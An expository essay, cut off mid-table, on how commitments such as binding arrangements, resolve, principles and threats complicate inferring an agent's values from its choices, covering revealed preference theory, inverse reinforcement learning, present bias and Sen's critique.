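# Inferring an agent's values from choices shaped by commitments

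## What it means to infer values from choices

Inferring values from choices means working out what a person, a firm or a machine wants from what it does. Economists have done this since the 1930s under the name of revealed preference, and computer scientists since 2000 under the name of inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest form assumes that an agent chooses the option it ranks highest. Commitments complicate that assumption. A commitment is anything that makes an agent choose differently from how its present tastes would lead it to choose, such as a locked savings account, a resolution, a moral rule or a threat.

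Suppose a man gives his bank card to a friend at noon, before an evening out, and asks for it back at midnight. He makes both choices freely. If the noon choice shows what he values, he wants to keep his money and the midnight request is a lapse. If the midnight request shows it, he wants another drink and misjudged at noon how much he would enjoy one. Or perhaps he cares about both and weighs them differently at different hours. If the friend refuses, the man keeps his savings, and someone who saw only his bank statement would conclude that he is thrifty, without knowing that he spent ten minutes pleading for his card.

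### Revealed preference, from Samuelson to Afriat

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could build a theory of the consumer from purchases alone. His aim, quoted in Isaac's lecture notes, was to free that theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". Such a theory starts from choice data, which record what the agent could have chosen on each occasion and what it did choose. For a shopper, these data are the day's prices and the bundle of goods bought. A preference is a ranking of all possible bundles, and a utility function represents that ranking by assigning higher numbers to better bundles.

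If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, economists say that x is revealed preferred to y. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, y cannot also be revealed preferred to x. For example, an agent buying two goods violates the axiom if it buys three units of the first and one of the second at prices (2,1), but one of the first and three of the second at prices (1,2).

| Prices | Agent buys | Cost of (3,1) | Cost of (1,3) |
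| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2,1) | (3,1) | 7 | 5 |
| (1,2) | (1,3) | 5 | 7 |

Both times, the agent paid 7 for one bundle when the other cost 5. If it always wants more of each good, the first purchase implies that it prefers (3,1) to (1,3) and the second implies the opposite, so no single ranking of the bundles fits both purchases.

The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it misses longer cycles, such as an agent revealing a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, published in 1950, forbids cycles of any length. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) recounts that Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed the observer knows what the shopper would buy at every possible price. In 1967, Sydney Afriat asked a more practical question, which was what follows from a finite list of purchases. His condition,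 which Hal Varian later named the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), allows ties and forbids only cycles in which, at some step, the agent passed over a bundle that was strictly cheaper than the one it bought.

By Afriat's theorem, a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase on it. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function, which ranks everything equal, fits any data, so the test can rule out some data only because the theorem assumes an agent that can always be made a little better off.

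The theorem also comes with a recipe. Give each purchase t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which stands for the worth of an extra unit of money on that occasion. The data pass if and only if numbers exist such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

where pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is the difference in cost between the two bundles at the prices of occasion t. For the agent in the table this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two yields 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive numbers can satisfy.

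Another agent facing the same prices with the same 7 to spend might buy (1,5) at prices (2,1) and (5,1) at prices (1,2). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 11, more than the agent had. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂, and they hold if both utility levels are 0 and both λs are 1. Afriat's construction then gives a utility function in which the utility of a units of the first good and b units of the second is the smaller of 2a + b − 7 and a + 2b − 7. Both purchases have utility 0, and nothing the agent could afford on either day has a higher utility.

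But the inequalities also hold with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, which makes (1,5) the better bundle, and with u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, which makes (5,1) better. So the theorem guarantees that some well-behaved utility function fits the choices, but it doesn't determine which one. Even if the agent is perfectly consistent, these two purchases don't show which bundle it prefers.

Observers need to know how serious a failure is and how much evidence a pass provides. Afriat measured failures by counting a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, then finding the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. For the agent in the table, that is 5/7, equivalent to wasting two sevenths of its money. Passes are harder to judge. If prices stay fixed and only the budget grows, shoppers who always spend the whole budget cannot fail, whatever they buy. Demuynck and Hjertstrand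 therefore compare the pass rate with the test's power, which researchers usually estimate by simulating shoppers who spend at random and counting how many fail.

### How an agent that has bound itself passes the tests

High power does not help with the man and his card. Suppose he and his friend agree instead that each week the friend will split the man's allowance of 8 equally between an envelope for groceries and an envelope for drinks, and make sure he spends each on its own purpose. When groceries cost 2 and drinks cost 1, he buys two units of groceries and four drinks. When the prices swap, he buys four units of groceries and two drinks. Each basket would have cost 10 at the other prices, which is more than his allowance, so there is no violation.

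A man who always splits his money equally between groceries and drinks buys exactly what a shopper would buy to maximize the number of groceries multiplied by the number of drinks, at any prices and on any budget. An observer could collect his purchases for decades, over widely varying prices, and never find an inconsistency. The observer would recover a simple utility function and might well mistake it for the man's values.

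Yet in the evening he would happily spend all the money on drink. When he made the arrangement at noon, he would have liked to spend a quarter on drink, but he settled for half because an even split was the only rule his friend would bother to enforce. The recovered function describes the envelopes, not what he wanted at either time. It will predict his shopping very well while the envelopes last, but badly once the friend moves away. His agreement to use the envelopes was also an informative choice, but it doesn't appear in the shopping data.

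Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, which describe a person's choices, from mental preferences, which describe his attitude to the options and bear on his well-being. They imagine someone who consistently does whatever makes him least happy, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. Because his choices are consistent, a ranking can explain them, but it is the reverse of his real ranking. The example doesn't involve a commitment, but consistency is no better evidence of values when a commitment produces it than when a bad rule of thumb does.

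They also describe a preference that choice does not reveal. Two players each pick a or b. Both like it best when they both pick a, second best when they both pick b, and least when they differ. A player's choice can show that he would rather match than mismatch, but not that he prefers both playing a to both playing b, because he never gets to choose between those two outcomes. In his critique of revealed preference, Sen goes further and questions whether preference is one thing.

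### From purchases to sequences of actions

In most behaviour, earlier choices affect which choices are available later. What the man does at noon changes what he can do at midnight, and an observer who treats the two choices separately misses that link. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, takes it into account. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists independently developed much the same mathematics in models they call dynamic discrete choice.

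The set-up has a few standard parts. A state describes the situation: the hour, say, the man's bank balance and who is holding the card. In each state the agent has a set of actions, such as handing over the card, asking for it, ordering a drink or going home. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, including the chance that the friend gives in. A reward function attaches a number to every state and action and represents what the agent values. A policy is a full description of what the agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. The textbook agent follows the policy that makes the expected value of

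r(s₀,a₀) + δ r(s₁,a₁) + δ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

as large as possible, where r is the reward, s and a are the state and action at each step, and the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off.

A planner is the rule that turns an agent's reward function into a policy. It can describe an agent that chooses optimally, or one that is hasty, forgetful or mistaken. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a known reward function to find a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. To make that inference, the observer has to assume a planner, which is the observer's behavioural model.

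Inferring an agent's values is more useful than copying its behaviour when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car buyers in Denmark, where the government had long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation. What Danes would buy under a low tax could not be predicted from their past purchases alone, so the researchers estimated the buyers' preferences and used them to compute behaviour under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

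A perfectly rational planner is an awkward behavioural model, since a single slip refutes it. The usual replacement is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

probability of a in state s = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

Here Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of everything that follows, the sum runs over the available actions a′, and σ sets the amount of noise. If two actions have Q values that differ by 1, the agent takes the better one about 73 percent of the time when σ is 1, about 98 percent when σ is 0.25, and about 56 percent when σ is 4. An observer can use the same formula to infer values from how often the agent chooses each action. If a man asks for his card on 73 nights out of 100, the observer infers that his Q value for asking is higher than for not asking by about σ.

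Doubling every reward and the noise together leaves behaviour unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine how large one unit of σ is. Rawat and Rust count the fact that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour among the main problems of both fields. The problem is worse when the planner is also unknown, because behaviour alone cannot then separate the planner from the reward.

The noise also means different things to different users of the formula. Economists usually treat it as the effect of things that the agent can see and the observer cannot, so every choice is optimal given what the agent knows. In inverse reinforcement learning, it comes from a term that rewards the agent for varying its actions. Readers often take it to mean mistakes. The difference matters for the man at the bar, because his midnight request could be an error if noise means mistakes, but never under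 the economists' reading. The observer can avoid this problem by letting the reward depend on the hour, and then conclude that the man enjoys giving his card away at noon and enjoys having it at midnight. That conclusion fits his behaviour perfectly without explaining why he does it.

### Plans that the agent does not keep

A better explanation starts from how people weigh the future. Under exponential discounting each further day of delay cuts a reward's weight by the same proportion, so a reward t days away gets the weight δᵗ. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight drops steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently afterwards, as the function 1/(1 + kt) does for a positive k. Economists mostly work with a simplified version, called quasi-hyperbolic. It values consumption x₁, x₂ and x₃ over three periods at

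u(x₁) + β[δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)]

with β below 1, so that everything except the present takes one additional cut.

The result is present bias, extra weight on immediate rewards that makes an agent reverse its earlier plans. *Who Are I* (2021) traces the observation back to Robert Strotz in the mid-1950s. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) illustrates it with Richard Thaler's example of apples. People who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. If β is 0.4, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and each apple is worth 1, then one apple today is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 0.8, so the agent takes the one. A year in advance, the same two options are worth 0.4 and 0.8, so the agent plans to wait for two. When the year is up, it can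 have one apple immediately, and it takes that instead. An exponential discounter never reverses its plan this way, because the ratio between the values of the two options stays the same however far in advance it considers them.

Agents differ in how they deal with their own reversals. A naïve agent does not foresee them, so the man plans on two drinks, keeps his card and stays until closing time. A sophisticated agent foresees the reversal and plans around it by giving the card away. A resolute agent sticks to the first plan despite the reversal. He keeps the card and goes home after two drinks, even though he wants a third.

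*Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) starts from the problem that inconsistency over time is a mismatch between plan and action, but choice data contain only the action. Behavioural economists therefore look for "smoking guns", such as a person who pays to restrict his own future options. Without such evidence, many different preferences can fit the same choices. In the model that Abbring and colleagues study, for any admissible values of β and δ there is a utility function that reproduces the observed choices exactly. The resolute man is even harder to identify, because his evening looks the same as that of someone who only ever wanted two drinks.

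### Four kinds of commitment

Handing over the card is a binding commitment, an earlier act that removes or penalises later options. Putting money in a savings account that charges for early withdrawal is another. Such an act changes the menu, the set of options from which the agent will later choose. An observer who does not know about it will think the agent turned down options that were actually unavailable or penalised.

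Resolve means keeping to an earlier plan while the tempting option is still open. For example, a woman who has given up smoking may carry a packet of cigarettes in her coat for months without lighting one. An observer who correctly sees that she could have smoked and didn't would naturally conclude that she no longer wants cigarettes, but that conclusion may be false.

A person makes a principled commitment, in Amartya Sen's sense, when she acts for the sake of a rule or cause and expects to end up worse off than if she had chosen an available alternative. For example, someone might buy a ticket on a tram that inspectors never board because she believes people ought to pay for what they use. She loses the fare and expects nothing in return. Her tastes need not have changed over time, and she may have no temptation to resist. Her purchase would suggest that she likes tickets more than money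 if it were treated as a plain preference.

A conditional commitment is a commitment to act only if something happens. Suppose a father driving his two children to the beach tells them that he will turn the car around if they hit each other again. He means it, though he would hate to do it. The children stop, and he drives on to the beach. His threat stopped the fighting, but an observer with a complete record of his driving would see only an ordinary trip to the beach.

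## Deciding which values are to be recovered

Suppose an observer concludes that the woman who buys a tram ticket no inspector will check prefers paying to riding free. Whether he is right depends on what "prefers" means, which more data cannot settle. If it means what she chooses, he is right, and she will pay again tomorrow. If it means what benefits her, he is wrong, because she loses the fare and gets nothing for it. If it means what she endorses, he is right, though he does not know why. He has to specify which of these he is trying to infer before anyone can judge whether he has succeeded.

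Economists have used "preference" to mean a description of what someone chooses, the motive behind the choice, or the person's welfare, often without saying which. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* recounts that Amartya Sen, in a 1973 paper, counted these three explanatory uses and three normative ones, in which economists treat satisfied preferences as a person's good, add them up to get the good of society, and appeal to them to define rational choice. Sen worried most about economists moving from describing someone's choices to judging what is good for her. An observer makes the same move if he fits a reward function to a woman's behaviour and then gives it to people who want to make her better off.

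### Sympathy, commitment and the rational fool

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, starts from the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 assumed that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth defended this assumption only for war and trade, and thought the typical man of his century was "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". Sen objects that people are moved by more than concern for themselves or for everyone. Family, friends, neighbours and social class also make claims on them, and he finds it hard to deny that these claims matter even when people negotiate a contract.

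Sen argues that revealed preference saves the assumption of egoism only by definition. If utility only represents choices, then anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are selfish, altruistic or a class-conscious militant. He adds that economists are not alone in thinking that choice is the only way to learn someone's attitude. His example is his qualifying examination in English literature at Calcutta University, where candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say whom they would choose.

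Sen argues that this approach assumes too little, because there are sources of information about people's preferences and welfare besides their choices. He argues that it also assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one.

Sen divides concern for others into sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, quotes his test. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If you feel no worse off, but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment, the principled kind among the four described above. Sympathy preserves the usual link between choice and welfare, because helping the victims also relieves your own distress, whereas commitment breaks that link because you act expecting to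 end up worse off.

Two people who each give 20 to a campaign against torture may look alike in its accounts, even if one gives purely to relieve her own distress and the other gives out of a commitment to stopping torture. If someone offered them, for 10, a pill that made them forget torture exists, the first donor would have reason to take it and save the other 10. The second would refuse, since forgetting about torture does nothing to stop it. An observer would need to see a choice like this one to learn what benefits each donor, and the donation record doesn't include one.

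Sometimes the act a person's principles require is also the best one for her, as it might be for a saint who loves nothing more than doing her duty. Under Sen's definition, she acts from commitment if she would still have chosen the act in at least one possible situation where it was not best for her. Since no such situation has arisen, her choices do not reveal her commitment, even though she has acted on it all her life.

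By that definition, people who act on commitments do not always choose what is best for themselves. Whether many people act on commitments is a factual question, and Sen expected the answer to vary from one field to another. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* lists his examples, which include voting, telling the truth when a lie would pay, contributing to public goods and working harder than one's contract requires. She also points out that his account does not require commitments to be good. Loyalty to a group can serve a bad cause, and oppressed people sometimes commit themselves to norms that treat them as second-class citizens. An observer who infers such a norm from their behaviour has found something they act on, but it would be strange to promote it on their behalf.

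Commitments to social norms can also make a person's choices fail the consistency tests. Cudd retells Sen's example of people taking turns to pick fruit from a basket that holds apples and one last mango. A guest who likes mangoes better takes the mango if she is the last to pick. If someone else is still waiting, she takes an apple, because she doesn't want to deprive them of the mango or look greedy. An observer who records only the fruit she takes finds that she prefers mangoes to apples and apples to mangoes. The observer can restore consistency by treating "the last mango, with someone waiting" as a different option from "a mango", but only if he knows about the norm. And if he redescribes the options whenever choices conflict, he will never find an inconsistency in anyone.

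Sen proposed giving the agent more than one ranking. A meta-ranking is a ranking of all the possible rankings of a set of actions. It orders them by how much the agent would like to have those preferences, or to act as if she had them. *Amartya Sen's commitments* illustrates this with someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She can order lamb or vegetables. She likes lamb more, but her meta-ranking puts the ranking "vegetables, then lamb" above "lamb, then vegetables". If she orders the vegetables, she may be acting on the preferences she would like to have instead of the ones she has.

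Her order alone cannot show this, since someone who simply likes vegetables would order the same thing. Her choices fall further short quickly as the menu grows. Three dishes can be strictly ranked in 6 ways, and those 6 rankings can themselves be strictly ranked in 720 ways, but a record of her choices from every menu of two or three dishes contains only four choices. Sen accepted this limit, writing that evidence about commitment "cannot be sought in the mere observation of actual choices" and must also come from introspection and discussion. The "rational fool" of his title is a person whose choices, interests and moral judgements all have to be represented by one all-purpose ordering.

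### Replies to Sen

*Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid 2007) collects essays by philosophers and economists on Sen's challenge, along with his response. Peter and Schmid describe the question of how committed action can be rational as still very much open. The replies to Sen differ on what an observer should look for.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, would keep a single ranking and change what it means. He argues that a preference should be an all-things-considered ranking, which reflects everything the agent thinks relevant, including her principles. In this sense, the woman on the tram prefers paying, partly because of her principle. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* adopts this sense and reports two more of Hausman's points. Sen had said that in "the usual sense" of preference, a person prefers x if she expects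 to be better off with x. Hausman replies that economists do not usually mean that. He also denies that preferences are simply choices, because someone alive today can prefer peace to war in the twenty-third century, but it is hard to see which of her choices could reveal that preference.

Hausman's proposal makes the observer's task more manageable, since one ranking is much easier to recover than a ranking of rankings, but it means that satisfying a preference no longer implies a benefit. Suppose the tram fare is 3 and the woman would pay up to 5 rather than ride free. An observer can reasonably predict that she will still pay if the fare rises to 4, but can't conclude that each ticket at the current fare makes her 2 better off, which is how an economist would normally read the difference between what a customer would pay and what she does pay. Anyone who adopts Hausman's sense of "preference"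 and still wants to know what is good for her has to investigate that separately. Sen preferred to keep several senses of the word in use because they give economists more tools, and here they would need more than one.

Hausman's ranking is still the agent's own. Philip Pettit's reply asks whether anyone ever acts on goals that are not. To see where the disagreement lies, it helps to have a distinction that Cudd takes from Sen, who broke the assumption of self-interest into three parts:

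- self-centred welfare, which means that a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes
- self-welfare goal, which means that her only goal is her own welfare
- self-goal choice, which means that she always chooses in pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are.

Sympathy conflicts only with self-centred welfare. A woman who makes famine relief her goal, at her own expense, also gives up the self-welfare goal, but she still acts on a goal of her own. Sen makes the more radical claim that commitment can also override self-goal choice. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he maintains that people can follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others. His main example is people who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating.

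Pettit accepts that commitments can modify a person's goals but doubts that any displace them. On the standard philosophical view, an agent is a being that acts to achieve its own goals. If a rule moves someone without becoming her goal, the behaviour is hardly her action, because something outside her is producing it. If the rule does become her goal, it has added to her goals without displacing them. Suppose a clerk closes the office at five sharp although she thinks the rule pointless. Pettit would look for a goal of hers that explains this, such as doing her job properly. Sen could say that she follows the rule while her own goals stay the same.

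Pettit's view suits anyone who infers reward functions, because the method assumes that behaviour serves some goal of the agent's. But the view loses the difference between following a rule and making it one's own. The clerk's behaviour will support a reward function with a bonus for closing at five, even though she might not count closing at five among her values.

Cudd tries to escape the dilemma by widening the idea of agency. People often follow absorbed norms without thinking about them, and she calls these tacit commitments. In her example, Anil picks a mango. If he does so to impress his girlfriend with his commitment to authentic Indian cooking, he is pursuing a goal of his own. If he does so because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland, the norm guides him without being his goal. Cudd counts both as his actions because both respond to norms. Schmid (2005), in *Beyond Self-Goal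 Choice*, looks instead to desires that people share. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs both want it at the bottom, and that goal seems to belong to the pair. An observer who studied only one of them might miss this goal and wrongly infer that he values walking backwards.

If Cudd is right, much ordinary behaviour is weak evidence of what people would endorse on reflection, because they have never reflected on it. In a 1986 article that Cudd discusses, Sen calls a choice rational if the agent would not reject it after reflection, and denies that reflective choice must maximise any particular thing. If such an agent's choices happened to be consistent, an observer could still fit a reward function to them, but it would summarise what she did even though she was not trying to maximise it.

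Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would consider most of this irrelevant to economics. In "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), they argue that economic models are about choices and their consequences, so evidence about feelings or brain activity can neither support nor refute the models. On their view, a person's utility function summarises what she would choose, and economists who say that a policy improves her welfare mean that she would choose it. They think that whether she would be happier with different tastes is a question for people whose job is more like a therapist's.

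This target is coherent and sufficient for many purposes. A transport planner who needs to know how many people will buy tickets at a fare of 4 can ignore their reasons. Gul and Pesendorfer also count choices among menus, such as whether to hand over a bank card, as choices like any other, so they have more evidence than it may appear. But they cannot call a consistent pattern of choice a mistake, or say that the woman on the tram has made a sacrifice. An observer who wants to know such things needs evidence that they have ruled out.

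In the same volume, Rubinstein and Salant still doubt that economists can ignore people's mental states, because choices alone do not show how well off people are. The observer must also decide what the options were. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, stacked in alphabetical order, and chooses A. He may have read both files and preferred A, or he may have ignored their contents and taken the file on top. As long as the files arrive in alphabetical order, his choices fit both explanations equally well.

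### When noon and seven o'clock disagree

So far we have assumed that the agent has only one set of preferences at a time. In a footnote to "Rational Fools", Sen credits the philosopher Derek Parfit with the point that an account based on choice must define a person's future interests by how she assesses them today, though she may assess them differently when the future comes. Sen also remarked that the passage of time makes it hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste.

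Suppose a woman picks a salad when she orders at noon for dinner at seven, but picks a burger when she orders from the same menu at seven. She has quasi-hyperbolic present bias, with β equal to 0.5 and δ close enough to 1 to ignore. The burger gives her more pleasure in the evening than the salad, but she sleeps badly and feels the effects the next day. The menu also has a pie, which she enjoys less than the burger and which has even worse after-effects.

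| Dish | Pleasure at seven | Effect the next day | Value judged at noon | Value judged at seven | Value without present bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salad | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Burger | 6 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Pie | 5 | −6 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

At noon all the consequences are in the future, so she halves them all, and the salad is worth 1.5 to her and the burger 1. At seven the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, but she still halves the effect on the next day. The burger is now worth 6 − 2 = 4 to her and the salad 3.

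The long-run criterion settles the conflict by setting β to 1, as in the last column. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used it in their 1999 work on procrastination, and it has been a common choice among economists who study present bias. By this standard, the salad is better for her, by 3 to 2, and choosing the burger is a lapse. The argument for it is that whenever she considers the dishes in advance, the factor of 0.5 applies equally to everything and cannot change their order. She prefers the burger only when it is in front of her.

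The noon order deserves trust here only because none of its consequences are immediate. If she were choosing her lunch at noon, the pleasures of lunch would be immediate and the same bias would apply. The criterion is therefore not equivalent to obeying the earlier self.

The observer also needs a reason to treat β as an error, and the choices do not supply one. A wedding guest might plan in the afternoon to leave at ten, then stay until two because she is enjoying herself. She may have been short-sighted at ten, or she may have failed in the afternoon to imagine how good the party would be. A formula that always favours the earlier plan would count her staying as a mistake in either case. An observer who wants to remove the present bias may also be unable to measure it because, as described earlier, the observed choices in Abbring and colleagues' model are compatible with any admissible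 β and δ.

In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel looked for a rule that avoids favoring some of an agent's conflicting choices over others. They describe each choice by the menu and the conditions under which the agent chooses, such as the time of day or how someone presents the options. They rank x over y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and whatever the conditions. If an agent's choices never conflict, the ranking matches that of ordinary revealed preference.

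The woman sometimes chooses the burger over the salad and sometimes the salad over the burger, so the rule ranks neither above the other. It ranks both above the pie, because she chooses either one over the pie at both noon and seven. A friend ordering for her could therefore rule out the pie with some confidence, but the rule wouldn't help the friend decide between the burger and the salad.

The rule cannot produce a cycle. If it ranked x over y, y over z and z over x, an agent offered all three could choose none of them, because she never chooses y when x is available, z when y is available, or x when z is available. But she must choose something, so every menu has at least one option that no other option beats. There may be many, because any option she chooses from a menu even once counts as unbeaten on that menu. The more her choices vary with the circumstances, the less the rule narrows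 down the options.

Bernheim and Rangel let the observer shorten the list by discarding suspect choices. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking left, although the traffic comes from the right. The observer can discard this choice because the visitors failed to take in the facts, and it doesn't show that they want to be hit. But the woman at dinner knows what is in a burger and how she will feel the next day. If the observer discards her choices at seven, the salad ranks above the burger, and discarding her choices at noon instead reverses the ranking. Evidence that she was distracted or misinformed on one of the occasions would justify discarding her choices on that occasion. If the observer discarded her burger choices because he believes people ought to eat salad, he would be reading his own values into hers.

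Commitments can make the rule look more decisive than it is. Suppose the kitchen refuses to change an order after noon, and she habitually orders early for that reason. The observer then sees many salads and no burgers. The rule puts the salad first, but only because the binding commitment has prevented the choices that would conflict with that ranking. Bernheim and Rangel's definition covers every occasion on which both dishes are available, including those the observer has not seen, and at seven she would still take the burger if she could.

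Resolve has a different effect. If she can change her order at seven but keeps the salad because she said she would, she chooses the salad both times, and the ranking inferred from even a complete record of her choices has the salad above the burger. That ranking may well match what she endorses, but it leaves out how much she wanted the burger, so whether the inference succeeds depends on which values it is meant to recover.

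### Whether there is a true preference underneath

Both the long-run criterion and the practice of discarding bad choices can suggest that a person has an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, and that haste, temptation and inattention distort how her choices express them. If so, the observer's job is to remove the distortions. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification and criticize it in "Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (2016).

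Behavioural economists often define a person's true preferences as those of an inner agent with full information, unlimited powers of thought and complete self-control. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake if the cake comes first on the counter and fruit if the fruit does. Even with all those powers, she might still choose this way. She may simply feel more like cake when she sees it first, and acting on that feeling need not involve any error of reasoning. So after the observer has removed every mistake, the person's choices may still depend on the order of the counter, and there may be no further preference to find.

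For the woman at dinner, this means that "Does she really prefer the salad?" may not have an answer. She prefers the salad at noon and the burger at seven, and perhaps neither preference is a distorted version of the other. The objection is strongest against the long-run criterion, which treats one part of the formula that describes her behaviour as her true self and the other part as a defect. It is weaker against the basic form of Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which only summarises choices and leaves conflicts unresolved. The rule becomes more open to the objection when the observer discards some choices in the hope that the rest will agree.

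Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden show that an inner rational agent need not exist, but they do not show that people never have stable values. Suppose a man has wanted to stop drinking for ten years, gives the same reasons each time anyone asks, and regrets every lapse. An observer has fairly good grounds for concluding that he endorses his wish to stop, and those grounds come from his reasons and regrets as much as from his choices. They are also specific to him, and an observer who drew the same conclusion about everyone who drinks more than they planned would again be assuming an inner rational agent.

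| Target | Evidence it needs | What commitment does to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent will choose (Gul and Pesendorfer) | Choices from varied menus, and knowledge of the restrictions on each | A binding commitment makes predictions fail when it lapses. A threat that the agent never has to carry out leaves the threatened act unobserved. |
| What benefits the agent | Evidence beyond choice, such as health, reported satisfaction and later regret | A principled commitment can lead the agent to choose against her own welfare. |
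| The agent's all-things-considered ranking (Hausman) | Choices, together with the agent's beliefs and her reasons | Principles count as part of the ranking. The observer still has to allow for options that a binding commitment removed. |
| The preferences the agent would like to have (Sen) | Introspection and discussion | Resolve and principled commitment may express these preferences, but habit and outside pressure can produce the same behaviour. |
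| The agent's long-run preferences | Choices made in advance and on the spot, an estimate of present bias, and a reason to treat it as an error | A binding commitment hides what the agent would do on the spot. Resolve hides the bias itself. |
| The ranking on which all the agent's choices agree (Bernheim and Rangel) | Choices from every occasion on which both options are available | A binding commitment removes conflicting choices from the record, so the ranking looks more complete than it is. |

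## Finding the commitments that the observed choices do not show

An observer who has decided which values to recover can still overlook a commitment, because some commitments work without the agent ever acting on them. The father driving to the beach never has to turn the car around, because his children believe his threat and behave. Game theorists call the situations that come up the "path of play". The part of his policy that made the children behave applies only to a situation off that path.

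Two agents with different values will therefore make the same observed choices if they differ only in what they would do in situations that never arise. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

### A threat that nobody tests

Suppose a bus company runs the only service between two towns, and a rival is deciding whether to start another. If the rival enters, the first company can share the route or fight by cutting its fares below cost. Its owner may like or dislike driving competitors out of business. Even if he dislikes it, he can promise his passengers that he will match any lower fare and pay them a total of 5 in compensation if he doesn't.

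| | Rival | Incumbent that likes fighting | Incumbent that dislikes fighting | The same incumbent after the promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival stays out | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rival enters, incumbent shares | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | −2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Without the promise, the reluctant incumbent would share the route, because sharing is worth 5 to it and fighting is worth 1. The rival can work this out, so it enters. After the promise, sharing is worth 0 to the incumbent and fighting is still worth 1, so it would fight, and the rival stays out. The incumbent has raised its earnings from 5 to 10 by making one of its own options worse. Thomas Schelling described this kind of move in 1956, when he argued that negotiators can gain by making it worse for themselves to back down.

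The observer sees one bus company, no rival and no fight. He would see the same if the incumbent liked fighting, if the rival had believed an empty threat, or if the rival had never been interested in the route. If he knows the rival's payoffs, he can infer a little about what the rival believes. A rival that expects a fight with probability p expects to earn 4(1 − p) − 2p, or 4 − 6p, from entering, so it stays out only if p is at least two thirds. But he can't infer from this why the incumbent would fight.

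The observer could not tell the two incumbents apart even by seeing the threat carried out. If a rival that had never heard of the promise entered, both incumbents would fight, one because 6 is better than 5 and the other because 1 is better than 0. The observer would learn more by waiting for the promise to expire, since the reluctant incumbent would then share the route. The promise is also evidence, because an incumbent that everyone knows to be aggressive doesn't need one, although an aggressive newcomer with no reputation might make one.

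### Cooperation that reveals the wrong ranking

The observer of the bus route has too few choices to work with. In a prisoner's dilemma he can see what both players choose and still get their ranking wrong. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, sets out the game with these payoffs for each player:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
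| Player cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Player defects | 4 | 2 |

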